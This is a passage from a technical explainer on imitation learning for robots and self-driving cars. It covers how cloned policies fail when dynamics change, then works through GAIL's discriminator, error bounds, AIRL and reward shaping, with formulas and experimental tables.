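Delay can also use up the margin. Santana mentions latency among the things that can affect a policy's control signals. If each correction in the example uses the car's position one step earlier, the car settles only if $bk$ is below 1, whereas without the delay the limit was 2. With $b = 1$, the flawed driver's copy now diverges, and even the good driver's copy swings from side to side forever.

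The same reasoning applies to more complicated systems. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) studies how the gap between the current state and a nearby recorded state changes over time. For small gaps, this depends on a matrix that combines how the system moves by itself with the product of how strongly actions affect the state and how steeply the policy's action changes with the state. In the lane example, the two factors in this product are $b$ and $-k$. Small gaps shrink if every eigenvalue of the matrix has a negative real part. The condition in the lane example looks different because that example moves in discrete steps.

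Ordinary cloning doesn't check this condition. Mehta and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective when the matrix is unstable. To compute it, they need a model of at least the robot's own dynamics, and the result holds only for the dynamics in that model. If $b$ changes after training, a policy that passed the check can become unstable.

### When the copy is too weak

A copied action can be too strong or too weak, depending on how the environment changes. Suppose the deployment car has sluggish steering, with $b = 0.5$. The flawed driver's forceful copy now has a factor of 0.25, which is better than the good driver's copy at 0.5. A copy of a cautious demonstrator with $k = 0.5$ has a factor of 0.75. To bring the car from 1 m to within 5 cm of the middle, the forceful copy takes 3 steps, the good driver's copy 5 and the cautious copy 11. On a short stretch of road, the cautious copy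 may run out of time.

The factors for all three drivers are:

| Effect of one unit of steering | Cautious driver, $k = 0.5$ | Good driver, $k = 1$ | Forceful driver, $k = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0.5$ | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $b = 1$ (demonstrations) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| $b = 1.5$ | 0.25 | −0.5 | −1.25 |

The cautious copy does best when the steering becomes more responsive, and the forceful copy does best when it becomes less responsive. In the demonstration environment, both drivers halve the distance at each step, so a score based only on that distance would not show which is safer to copy.

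Some changes also require a robot to use more force. In *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026), a robot slides a metal bracket along an aluminium groove with high and uneven friction, and it has to push harder where the resistance is greater. Several earlier methods instead assume that a robot should yield when the contact force rises, because yielding prevents jams and limits the force.

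Some changes make the demonstrated action wrong at any strength. *ADAIL* (Lu and Tompson, 2020) uses CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole by moving left or right, and reverses the direction of the force in some versions. The demonstrated push then moves the cart the wrong way. This corresponds to a negative $b$ in the lane example. With $b = -1$, the factor is $1 + k$, so every copy diverges, and the forceful one diverges fastest.

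### Stiff controllers

The policy sets a target position, and a low-level controller moves the robot arm towards it. The controller applies a torque of roughly $K_p$ times the distance to the target minus $K_d$ times the current speed, where $K_p$ is its stiffness and $K_d$ its damping. If the controller is stiff, a small error in the target produces a large force.

Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, tested how stiffness and damping affect cloning. They took demonstrations in simulation and recalculated the target positions for many combinations of the two settings, so that the robot moved almost identically in every dataset and only the recorded actions differed. On all six tasks, clones succeeded most often with low stiffness and high damping. These clones made larger errors in predicting the recorded actions, but the softer controllers reduced the effect of those errors.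 The same pattern held on a real robot arm, with 100 new demonstrations for each of four settings.

A robot can still resist being moved when its controller is soft. Bronars and colleagues trained one policy that held its position firmly through a soft controller and another that yielded through a stiff one. The controller does change how much force a given mistake produces. The researchers also found that robots in several large public datasets followed their commands very closely, which suggests that stiff controllers are the usual choice.

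Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, worked out the effect for a single joint whose target is subject to independent random errors. If $\sigma^2$ measures the size of these errors and $m$ is the mass that the joint moves, the long-run variances of the position error and the velocity error are

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{position}) = \frac{\sigma^2 K_p}{2K_d}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{velocity}) = \frac{\sigma^2 K_p^2}{2K_d\,m}$$

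Doubling the stiffness doubles the variance of the position error, and doubling the damping halves it. Seo's analysis compares controllers rather than environments, but its formulas can also be used to estimate the effect of a lighter load. Halving the mass doubles the velocity variance but leaves the position variance unchanged, so the same copying errors make the arm move faster without taking it further from its path. This holds only if the errors stay independent and the same size, which is doubtful once the robot reaches unfamiliar states.

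The clearest example of a policy that worked stably in one environment but made a robot shake in another comes from reinforcement learning. Bronars and colleagues trained policies in simulators matched to a real arm, then ran them on the arm without further training. With stiff, heavily damped controllers, the arm often oscillated rapidly, although the same controllers were stable when they received smooth commands. Varying the simulator's parameters by 10 per cent during training did not stop the oscillation. Across all settings, sending commands 10 times a second instead of 100 reduced the share of runs in which the arm shook from 21.8 to 5.0 per cent, probably because the joints had time to settle between commands. The feedback loop between policy and controller would matter in the same way for a cloned policy, but this experiment did not test cloned policies.

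### Pressing too hard on unfamiliar surfaces

Few experiments have measured whether a cloned policy uses too much force after the environment changes. The most direct is in *Contact-Aware Imitation Learning Through Contact Factorization* (Hong, Song and colleagues, 2026). A robot arm had to draw an "S" with a marker on a paper cup without crushing it. People demonstrated the task 200 times on ordinary cups, using a handheld gripper that recorded the force. Without further training, the researchers then tested the robot on cups covered with grippy PVC tape, smooth plastic or wet plastic.

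The experiments compared several versions of the policy. One used only camera images and the gripper's position. Another also received the measured force but did not output a force. A third both received and commanded forces in physical units. The full method used relative units, which it converted into physical forces with a running estimate of the surface's friction.

The table shows how many times in ten trials the robot succeeded, pressed too hard, or pressed too weakly. In the remaining trials, the marker lost contact or moved along the wrong path.

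| Version | Ordinary cup | PVC tape | Plastic | Wet plastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0 / 8 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 5 | 1 / 0 / 3 | 2 / 0 / 1 |
| Measured force as input | 0 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 3 | 1 / 0 / 9 | 0 / 0 / 10 |
| Forces in physical units | 8 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 6 / 0 | 5 / 5 / 0 | 6 / 0 / 0 |
| Full method | 10 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 1 |

The clone that commanded physical forces best fits the explanation that a clone repeats stored actions. It never pressed too hard on the ordinary cup, but did so in 11 of its 30 trials on the new surfaces. A stored force can be too large when a surface has less sliding friction. For example, dragging a marker that presses down with 4 newtons takes about 2 newtons of sideways force if the friction coefficient is 0.5, but only 0.8 newtons if it is 0.2. A clone that had learned to apply 2 newtons would push sideways two and a half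 times as hard as necessary on the more slippery surface.

This calculation suits the smooth plastic better than the tape, which had more friction than the ordinary cup. With the tape, the same pressure may have produced enough drag to deform the cup. Hong and colleagues say only that the failures are consistent with a change in the scale of the forces. The full method supports this explanation somewhat, since it kept its policy fixed, rescaled its input and output forces, and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials.

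The other two clones did not become more forceful on the new surfaces. The camera-only clone pressed too hard in eight of ten trials on the ordinary cup, but in only one of 30 on new surfaces. The clone with force as an input never pressed too hard. It usually pressed too weakly, except on the tape, where it more often moved along the wrong path. Together, the three clones pressed too hard in 12 of their 90 trials on new surfaces and too weakly in 31. Changing the cup's shape had a different effect from changing its surface. In 20 trials on folded and wrinkled cups, the clone with physical forces never pressed too hard, and its 11 failures came from weak pressure or lost contact.

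Each combination had ten trials, so these counts are rough. They are good evidence that a clone can become too forceful after a change, but not that it usually does.

Excessive force after a change may also have causes other than the change. In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained one on 100 demonstrations per task and tested it under the same conditions. The standard model succeeded in 15 per cent of attempts with a key and 30 per cent with a plug. In some failures the robot used too much force, such as when it kept pushing the key after it had reached the end of the lock. In others it stopped before the plug was fully in its socket. An experiment on changed dynamics therefore needs a baseline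 from the old environment, and Hong and colleagues provide one.

### Cars that go too fast and cars that don't move

For driving, the closest measurement appears to come from policies that learned by practice rather than cloning. *SceneFactory* (2026) compares two policies in a driving simulator, each trained for about 314 million steps. One trained only on dry roads, while the other spent a tenth of its training on wet roads and received information about the weather. On a moderately wet road, both succeeded in about 78 per cent of cases.

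The policies differed in how severe their near-collisions were. The researchers measured the braking a car would have needed to avoid a crash, and averaged each car's highest value. This average rose from 50.2 metres per second squared on dry roads to 58.7 on wet ones for the dry-road policy, but fell from 37.1 to 27.8 for the other policy. No ordinary car can brake that hard, so the figures are best read as a scale of severity. The dry-road policy's driving became riskier on wet roads, but its collision rate was 6.3 per cent on both surfaces.

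Experiments with cloned drivers have mostly changed the surroundings rather than the way the car handles. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) cloned a scripted driver in one simulated town and tested the cloned policy in another with different buildings, shadows and weather (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*). The success rate fell from 97 to 90 per cent on empty roads and from 42 to 24 per cent in dense traffic.

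Two of these clones were trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. In dense traffic in the new town, one was too forceful, applying more throttle and colliding more often, particularly with the backs of other cars. The other was too timid. It had fewer collisions but tended to stop when nothing threatened it, and ran out of time more often. If the researchers had trained and tested only one of them, they could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how clones fail in a new town.

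The extreme case of timidity is a car that stops and doesn't start again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the *inertia problem*. In the recordings, a car that is standing still, for instance at a red light, is nearly always still standing a moment later. The policy receives the car's speed as an input, so training can link zero speed with no throttle, whatever the traffic light shows. Once the car has stopped for any reason, that link can keep it stopped. A cloned policy that keeps braking because it has just braked fails in much the same way.

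Codevilla and colleagues counted a failure as inertia if the car had not tried to use the throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew as they increased the training data from 2 to 100 hours, because the extra hours added much ordinary driving and waiting but little variety. They reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use visible cues such as free road ahead. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart.

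## How does adversarial imitation work, and why do its errors compound less?

Behaviour cloning trains a learner by comparing its actions with the demonstrator's, without observing where the learner's actions lead. In adversarial imitation, the learner acts in an environment during training, so the consequences of its mistakes affect what it learns. To show the benefits and drawbacks of this, we assume for now that the demonstration, practice and deployment environments are identical.

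### The training loop

GAIL, the method that Ho and Ermon introduced, uses a set of recordings and two neural networks, the policy and the discriminator. Both networks start with random weights. Training then repeats four steps:

1. *Run the policy.* The learner acts in the practice environment and stores the pairs of state and action that result. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, Ho and Ermon collected 50,000 pairs per round.
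2. *Train the discriminator.* The discriminator receives some of the learner's pairs and some of the demonstrator's. Its output $D(s,a)$, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. Training adjusts its weights to make these estimates more accurate.
3. *Turn the output into a reward.* GAIL uses $r(s,a) = -\log(1 - D(s,a))$. This is close to zero for pairs that clearly came from the learner, and grows as $D$ approaches 1.
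4. *Improve the policy.* A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the episode. Ho and Ermon's algorithm limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update, because estimates from a batch of practice are noisy.

The learner has to practise again each round because its behaviour has changed. Suppose it already steers like the demonstrator but brakes too late. The discriminator can then tell the two apart only by their braking, so the reward starts to favour earlier braking. Training is complete when the discriminator can do no better than guess and outputs 0.5 for every pair.

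The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log(1 - D(s,a))\right] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\pi$ is the learner's, and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs that arise when that policy acts. The discriminator raises the first two terms by giving high scores to the demonstrator's pairs and low scores to the learner's. The policy lowers the second term by producing pairs that score highly. $H(\pi)$ measures how randomly the policy acts, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training encourages randomness. Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on eight of their nine tasks. They define $D$ the other way round, as the probability that a pair came from the learner, but the method is the same.

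### Matching occupancy measures

A policy's *occupancy measure* describes how often it visits each pair of state and action in a given environment. Later visits usually count for less, by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

An occupancy measure combines the policy's choices with their consequences. If a clone steers slightly too far left in every state, comparing actions shows only a small error, but comparing occupancy measures also shows that the car spends most of its time on the wrong side of the lane.

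For any fixed policy, the best possible discriminator outputs the demonstrator's share of the visits to each pair:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi^*}(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

Suppose one pair makes up 2 per cent of the demonstrator's visits and 6 per cent of the learner's. Then $D$ is 0.25 and the reward is about 0.29. If the percentages are swapped, $D$ is 0.75 and the reward is about 1.39. If they are equal, the reward is about 0.69. The learner therefore gains by visiting more often the pairs that it visits less than the demonstrator does.

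With this discriminator, the first two terms of the objective become, apart from constants, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two occupancy measures, which measures how different two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. GAIL therefore searches for the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the demonstrator's. Ho and Ermon point out that, within one environment, only one policy produces any given occupancy measure, so a perfect match would recover the demonstrator's action probabilities in every state the demonstrator visits. The environment's dynamics determine which occupancy measures are possible.

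Matching the recordings exactly would be a mistake. They are a finite sample, so an exact match would forbid every state they leave out, including a position one centimetre from a recorded one. A discriminator network of limited flexibility avoids this because it gives similar scores to similar states. But it can also be too limited. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, give the extreme case of a discriminator that can only output constants, which cannot distinguish between any two policies, however badly the learner performs.

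### How the learner finds its way back

When the car drifts onto the verge while practising, a well-trained discriminator's score falls close to zero, and so does the reward. In the lane, where the car drives much like the demonstrator, the reward is about 0.69 per step. With ten steps left, a learner that stays on the verge collects almost no reward, while one that steers back within two steps collects about 5.5. Reinforcement learning therefore favours steering back, although no recording shows how to do it.

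The same calculation discourages the actions that led to the verge. The discriminator may not penalise a slight left turn itself, but the policy update includes all the reward that follows, which is small if the turn ends on the grass.

In DAgger, the demonstrator supplies the right action for recovering from a mistake. A GAIL learner, as Ho and Ermon note, has to find that action by trying actions at random, which takes far more practice. It may also recover in a way the demonstrator wouldn't, because every action on the verge scores close to zero and the reward hardly distinguishes a gentle return to the road from a violent one.

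### Quadratic and linear bounds

Xu, Li and Yu compared the worst cases for cloning and GAIL in tasks with discounted rewards. In these tasks, the *effective horizon* $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of the horizon $T$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 steps. If $V$ is a policy's expected discounted return and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, then

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{\text{clone}}) \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{action}}}, \qquad V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{\text{GAIL}}) \le \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{occupancy}}}$$

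where $C$ does not depend on the horizon. The error $\epsilon_{\text{action}}$ is the average divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in the demonstrator's states, and $\epsilon_{\text{occupancy}}$ is the divergence between their occupancy measures. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the effective horizon ten times longer. For the same errors, the bound for cloning becomes 100 times larger and the bound for GAIL 10 times larger.

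The linear bound follows almost directly from the definition of the occupancy measure. The discounted visits in an episode add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the return is the sum of each visit's weight times its reward. If the learner and the demonstrator make nearly the same visits, their returns can't differ by much. There is no further compounding to account for, because the occupancy measure already includes the states that the learner's errors led to.

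However, the two errors are different quantities, and a small occupancy error is harder to achieve. Xu, Li and Yu say their result does not mean that GAIL is better overall, and that the linear bound is useful only if training makes the occupancy error small.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, extended the comparison by sorting imitation methods according to what they match. A *moment* is the average of some function over a policy's behaviour, such as the car's mean speed or the share of time it spends off the road. If the learner matches the demonstrator on every function in a set that includes the task's reward, it earns the same return, even if nobody knows which function is the reward. In the table, $\epsilon$ is the remaining mismatch per step and $u$ is again the cost of recovering from one mistake:

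| What the learner matches | Needs practice | Needs the demonstrator on call | Worst-case loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, in its own episodes | Yes | No | Order $\epsilon T$ | GAIL |
| Long-term values of actions, in the demonstrator's states | No | No | Order $\epsilon T^2$ | Cloning |
| Long-term values of actions, in its own states | Yes | Yes | Up to order $\epsilon u T$ | DAgger |

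In one of their examples, the learner steps off a cliff at the start of an episode with probability 0.05. Suppose the episode has $T = 100$ steps and every step at the bottom adds 1 to the loss, so the expected loss is about 5. A method that compares actions in the demonstrator's states measures a 5 per cent error at one step in 100, which averages 0.0005 per step. GAIL's discriminator also picks up the steps at the bottom, where the demonstrator never goes. These make up 5 per cent of all the learner's steps, so the average is 0.05. Multiplying 0.0005 by $T^2$ gives 5, and so does multiplying 0.05 by $T$. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the fault counts 100 times as much in GAIL's training.

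Practice doesn't make a mistake less harmful if the learner can't correct it, as when it steps off a cliff. As episodes get longer, the learner must step off less and less often to keep the mismatch in occupancy constant. Swamy and colleagues conclude that neither GAIL nor DAgger reliably prevents error from growing quadratically with episode length in such cases.

GAIL's stronger guarantee also comes with a harder search. In another of their examples, every action leads to a different branch of a tree. With three actions and 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion routes, and a learner that matches whole episodes may have to search through all of them. Cloning only has to choose among three actions at each of 20 recorded states, or 60 options in all. In *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved that, without further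 assumptions, no method that, like GAIL, learns a reward from demonstrations and practises on it is efficient in the worst case. They also found a structural condition under which such methods can be efficient and still avoid compounding errors.

### What practice adds when cloning already works

Foster and colleagues showed that cloning can avoid quadratic growth under certain conditions. They also proved that practice cannot improve on cloning for every learner that meets those conditions. Their proof uses a problem with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies. With up to one point of reward per step and $n$ recorded episodes, every method loses at least on the order of $T/n$. This holds even when mistakes are easy to correct and the learner can practise, knows the dynamics and can question the demonstrator.

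Practice can still help with other sets of policies, or when the learner cannot represent the demonstrator's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes one such benefit for learners that can query the demonstrator in the states they reach. These learners only need to represent each action's value, which is often easier than representing the demonstrator's policy. GAIL doesn't query the demonstrator, so this result doesn't directly apply to it.

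Adversarial imitation may also need fewer demonstrations because the learner gets part of the information from practice. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain this by separating a policy into reward and dynamics. A competent driver's behaviour, for example, depends on the goal and on how the car responds. Cloning has to learn the combined result from the demonstrations alone, whereas their method estimates the reward from the demonstrations and the dynamics from practice.

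In each round, the learner drives one episode and updates the reward to separate its behaviour from the demonstrator's. It then keeps every dynamics model that fits the episodes so far almost as well as the best one, and picks the combination of model and policy with the highest predicted return. If the prediction is wrong, the next episode provides evidence against that model, so the learner explores where it is still uncertain about the dynamics.

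Suppose there are 1,000 possible rewards and a million possible models of the dynamics. Each combination could call for a different policy, so there could be up to a billion policies. The number of demonstrations each guarantee requires grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which are policies for cloning and rewards for adversarial imitation. The logarithm of a billion is three times that of 1,000, so if the demonstrator randomises, cloning would need about three times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee, ignoring constants. Cloning needs fewer when there are few possible policies and many possible rewards.

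Cloning also has an advantage when the demonstrator doesn't randomise its actions. Halving the permitted loss then doubles the number of demonstrations required for cloning, but generally quadruples it for the adversarial method. The difference is smaller when returns vary little between episodes.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (*Provable Benefits of Regularization*, 2026) reached the faster rate with an adversarial method, even for demonstrators that randomise. They added one penalty for large rewards and another for moving far from a reference policy, which can be a cloned one. With $N$ demonstrations and $K$ practice episodes, the error is at most of order $1/K + 1/N$. This error includes the penalties, so it can't be compared directly with a loss in the task's return.

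The methods differ in what they have to estimate and how much data they need. Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss or, in the last row, the permitted error with penalties included:

| Method | Estimated from demonstrations | Estimated from practice | Demonstrations | Practice episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, demonstrator does not randomise | Policy | Nothing | Order $1/\varepsilon$ | None |
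| Cloning, demonstrator may randomise | Policy | Nothing | Order $1/\varepsilon^2$ | None |
| Li and colleagues | Reward | Dynamics | Order $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Order $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | Reward | Long-term values of actions | Order $1/\varepsilon$ | Order $1/\varepsilon$ |

Zhou and colleagues themselves write that the success of cloning rules out any universal claim that practice is necessary.

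### Comparisons in an unchanged environment

The original GAIL experiments found large advantages over cloning, especially with few demonstrations. Ho and Ermon kept only about 50 pairs of state and action from each demonstration. Some of their average returns were:

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
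| Humanoid, a simulated walking figure | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher, a simulated arm | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

Behaviour cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher. With four demonstrations, GAIL's average score was below the −43.2 of a random policy, though its results varied widely. Some of GAIL's lead on other tasks probably came from a weak cloning baseline, which Spencer and colleagues later improved on.

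Behaviour cloning and GAIL have almost the same average score in the *Benchmark Summary* of imitation, an open-source library. The benchmark covers five simulated movement tasks with ten runs each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. Cloning averages 0.932, GAIL 0.939 and DAgger 0.995. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of GAIL that aims to recover a reusable reward, averages 0.792. GAIL is clearly better than cloning on Ant, at 0.995 against 0.844. On Swimmer, GAIL averages 0.845 against cloning's 0.935, and its standard deviation between runs is 0.254, about eight times that of cloning.

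Driving gives better evidence about compounding, because small steering errors can take a car off the road. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained policies on 45 minutes of recorded traffic from each of two American highways. The policies controlled acceleration and turning ten times a second. The researchers tested them on 1,000 ten-second scenes, running each scene 20 times in the same simulator used to train GAIL.

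Cloning predicted the real cars' movements better than GAIL for about the first two seconds, and then its errors accumulated. Among the learned policies, only those trained with GAIL stayed on the road for long stretches, and they had the lowest collision rates. A memory of earlier observations improved GAIL but mostly did not help cloning. The inputs included a signal that the car had left the road, which probably helped the discriminator detect this mistake easily.

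On straight roads, where people hold the wheel still, the GAIL policy with memory kept alternating between small left and right turns. It also collided about as often as a rule-based driver that should never collide. Kuefler and colleagues suspect that the simulator caused these collisions, because the other cars mostly replayed their recorded movements and could not fully react.

A more recent comparison, *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues, 2024), separates the effect of practice from that of the discriminator. It uses drone recordings of German motorway entries and exits, and tests each policy on 552 ten-second scenes in which the policy controls about 26 vehicles at once.

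Besides cloning and adversarial imitation, they tested a supervised method in which the policy also practises, by driving through a whole scene in a simulator. Training compares the resulting positions with the recorded ones. The simulator is differentiable, so training can calculate how a small change in an early action would have affected every later position, and can correct an action that causes trouble five seconds later. Their adversarial method also used these calculations, unlike the original GAIL.

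| Training | Vehicles that collided | Time off the road | Average distance from the recorded path over 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 2.67% | 6.42% | 2.22 m |
| Adversarial, with a cloning term | 1.70% | 2.95% | 1.95 m |
| Supervised practice | 0.51% | 0.68% | 1.25 m |
| Adversarial and supervised practice | 0.39% | 0.59% | 0.93 m |

Both forms of practice beat cloning, and supervised practice beat the adversarial version. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from letting the learner experience the effects of its actions, whether or not a discriminator provides the feedback. Bitzer and colleagues caution that the ranking may depend on how well they tuned the adversarial method. Motorway traffic may also suit supervised practice, because it often leaves only one sensible action. Where a driver could reasonably pass an obstacle on either side, penalising distance from one recorded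 path would discourage a good alternative.

### Practice, tuning and instability

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon ran 500 rounds of 50,000 steps on HalfCheetah, or 25 million steps, and 75 million on Humanoid. A car making ten decisions a second would have to drive nonstop for about 29 days to complete 25 million steps. Reinforcement learning had needed a similar number of steps to train the demonstrators from the true reward. In such cases, imitation removes the need to write a reward but does not reduce the interaction required.

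Later versions need less practice because they reuse experience from earlier in training. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared four reinforcement learning algorithms. The three that could learn from earlier policies' experience needed much less practice than the one that relied almost entirely on fresh data.

Orsini and colleagues also showed how much tuning the method can need. They varied more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 agents on ten combinations of task and demonstrations. Rescaling the inputs to a standard range often mattered more than the choice of algorithm, and could help or hurt depending on the task. The best learning rate for the discriminator could be 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Settings that worked well with demonstrations from trained agents were not always the best for human demonstrations.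 They ranked the settings by the task's true reward, which people who use imitation often don't have.

The reward formula can itself encourage the wrong behaviour. The usual $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so a learner can gain by making the episode last longer. The alternative $\log D$ is always negative, so a learner may gain by ending the episode early, for instance by crashing. On tasks where good behaviour leads to longer episodes, the positive reward can therefore produce good scores without much imitation. Orsini and colleagues found that the positive reward's advantage disappeared when they added an explicit final state, which lets the discriminator score what happens after an episode ends.

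Training can also be unstable because the learner and the discriminator each keep changing while the other trains. If the discriminator becomes too accurate, everything the learner does scores close to zero, and small improvements barely change the score. Limiting the discriminator's flexibility helps on harder tasks, while easier tasks needed no such limits. Standard techniques from supervised learning often worked as well as those designed for adversarial training. In the traffic experiments by Bitzer and colleagues, one adversarial version, which allowed for several possible actions at each moment, ended up an average of 7.8 metres from the recorded paths, with a standard deviation of 8.3 metres across five runs.

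Orsini and colleagues found that starting from a cloned policy gave a very small overall gain, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up learning. The policy usually got worse soon after adversarial training began. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the reward, which comes from a discriminator that hasn't been trained yet. The first updates therefore push a good policy towards random targets. In the paper's analysis, the resulting error shrinks only as the number of training rounds grows.

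Their solution takes the starting reward from the cloned policy too, using the log-probability that the policy gives to each action. They assume that the demonstrator chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability. The log-probability of an action then equals its true reward, minus the value of the current state, plus the expected value of the next one. Over an episode, all the state values cancel except the starting state's, which is the same for every policy, so the new reward ranks policies in the same order as the true one. In experiments, this method outperformed existing adversarial methods, and it needs only ordinary cloning before practice begins.

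## Can a reward learned from the demonstrations be reused in the new environment?

A driver wants much the same thing on ice as on a dry road, but has to act differently to get it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* therefore infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a new policy on that reward under the new dynamics. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual argument that even a slight change in the dynamics, such as more noise, can make a policy unusable but leaves the reward unchanged.

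In the lane example, suppose a learner has correctly inferred that the good driver's reward is $-x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the middle of the lane. When $b$, the effect of one unit of steering, rises from 1 to 1.5, the learner practises with this reward and lowers its gain from 1 to $2/3$, so the car still returns to the middle in one step. An exact copy of the driver keeps its gain of 1.

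The difficulty is that many different rewards explain the same driving, and some of them give bad policies once $b$ changes.

### Why GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable

The reward GAIL learns comes from its discriminator, which outputs 0.5 everywhere once GAIL has converged. An agent trained on the saved discriminator in the new environment would therefore get as much reward for a step on the verge as for one in the lane.

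Stopping training earlier doesn't solve this. The discriminator is still trained to distinguish the demonstrator from the most recent learner, and if that learner has stopped drifting onto the verge, training no longer pushes the verge's score down. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) concludes that such a reward depends on both the dynamics and the policy it was trained against.

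### AIRL's discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a usable reward remains at the end. Their method, AIRL, alternates between discriminator and policy as GAIL does, but its discriminator has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Training adjusts only the function $f$. The other term, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the learner's current probability of taking the action, which the program can look up. The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $f - \log \pi$.

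At convergence $D$ is again 0.5, but here this means $\exp f$ equals $\pi$, which by then matches the demonstrator's policy. If the driver brakes at 80 per cent of yellow lights, $f$ is $\log 0.8 = -0.22$ for braking and $\log 0.2 = -1.61$ for driving on, whereas GAIL would reward both equally.

AIRL makes the same assumption as the method that takes its starting reward from a cloned policy: better actions are exponentially more likely. The function $f$ then equals the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is in the long run than the state's overall value. Unfortunately, this is close to being a description of the demonstrator's policy. In the lane, and ignoring randomness, the good driver loses $x^2$ now and nothing afterwards, so the value of being at $x$ is $-x^2$. With discount factor $\gamma$, the advantage of a correction $u$ at $b = 1$ is

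$$-x^2 - \gamma (x+u)^2 + x^2 = -\gamma (x+u)^2$$

This reward is highest at $u = -x$ for any value of $b$. A policy trained on it at $b = 1.5$ would therefore learn a gain of 1, as the clone does. At $b = 2$, the car would swing from side to side forever while earning the maximum reward at every step.

### Reward shaping

The advantage is the true reward with a *shaping* term added. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, this term is

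$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potentials cancel over an episode, just as the state values do in the reward taken from a cloned policy. Shaping can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best, so you generally can't tell from demonstrations in one environment whether a reward includes shaping.

The term cancels under any dynamics if it uses the state that actually comes next. But when the reward depends only on the state and action, the term uses the next state that the *old* dynamics would have produced, so it may not cancel in the new environment. In the lane example, the expression $x+u$ encodes the old dynamics.

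An example from Fu and colleagues can be pictured as a hall with two doors. The left door leads to room A and the right door to room B, and the agent always returns to the hall. The agent earns 1 point for coming back from A and loses 1 for coming back from B. A shaped reward could give 1 point for choosing the left door and take away 1 for choosing the right. Both rewards make the left door the best choice. If somebody swaps the rooms, an agent trained on the original reward learns to go right, while an agent trained on the shaped reward keeps going left and loses a point under the original reward on every trip.

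### The state-only theorem

To keep the shaping out of the reward, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

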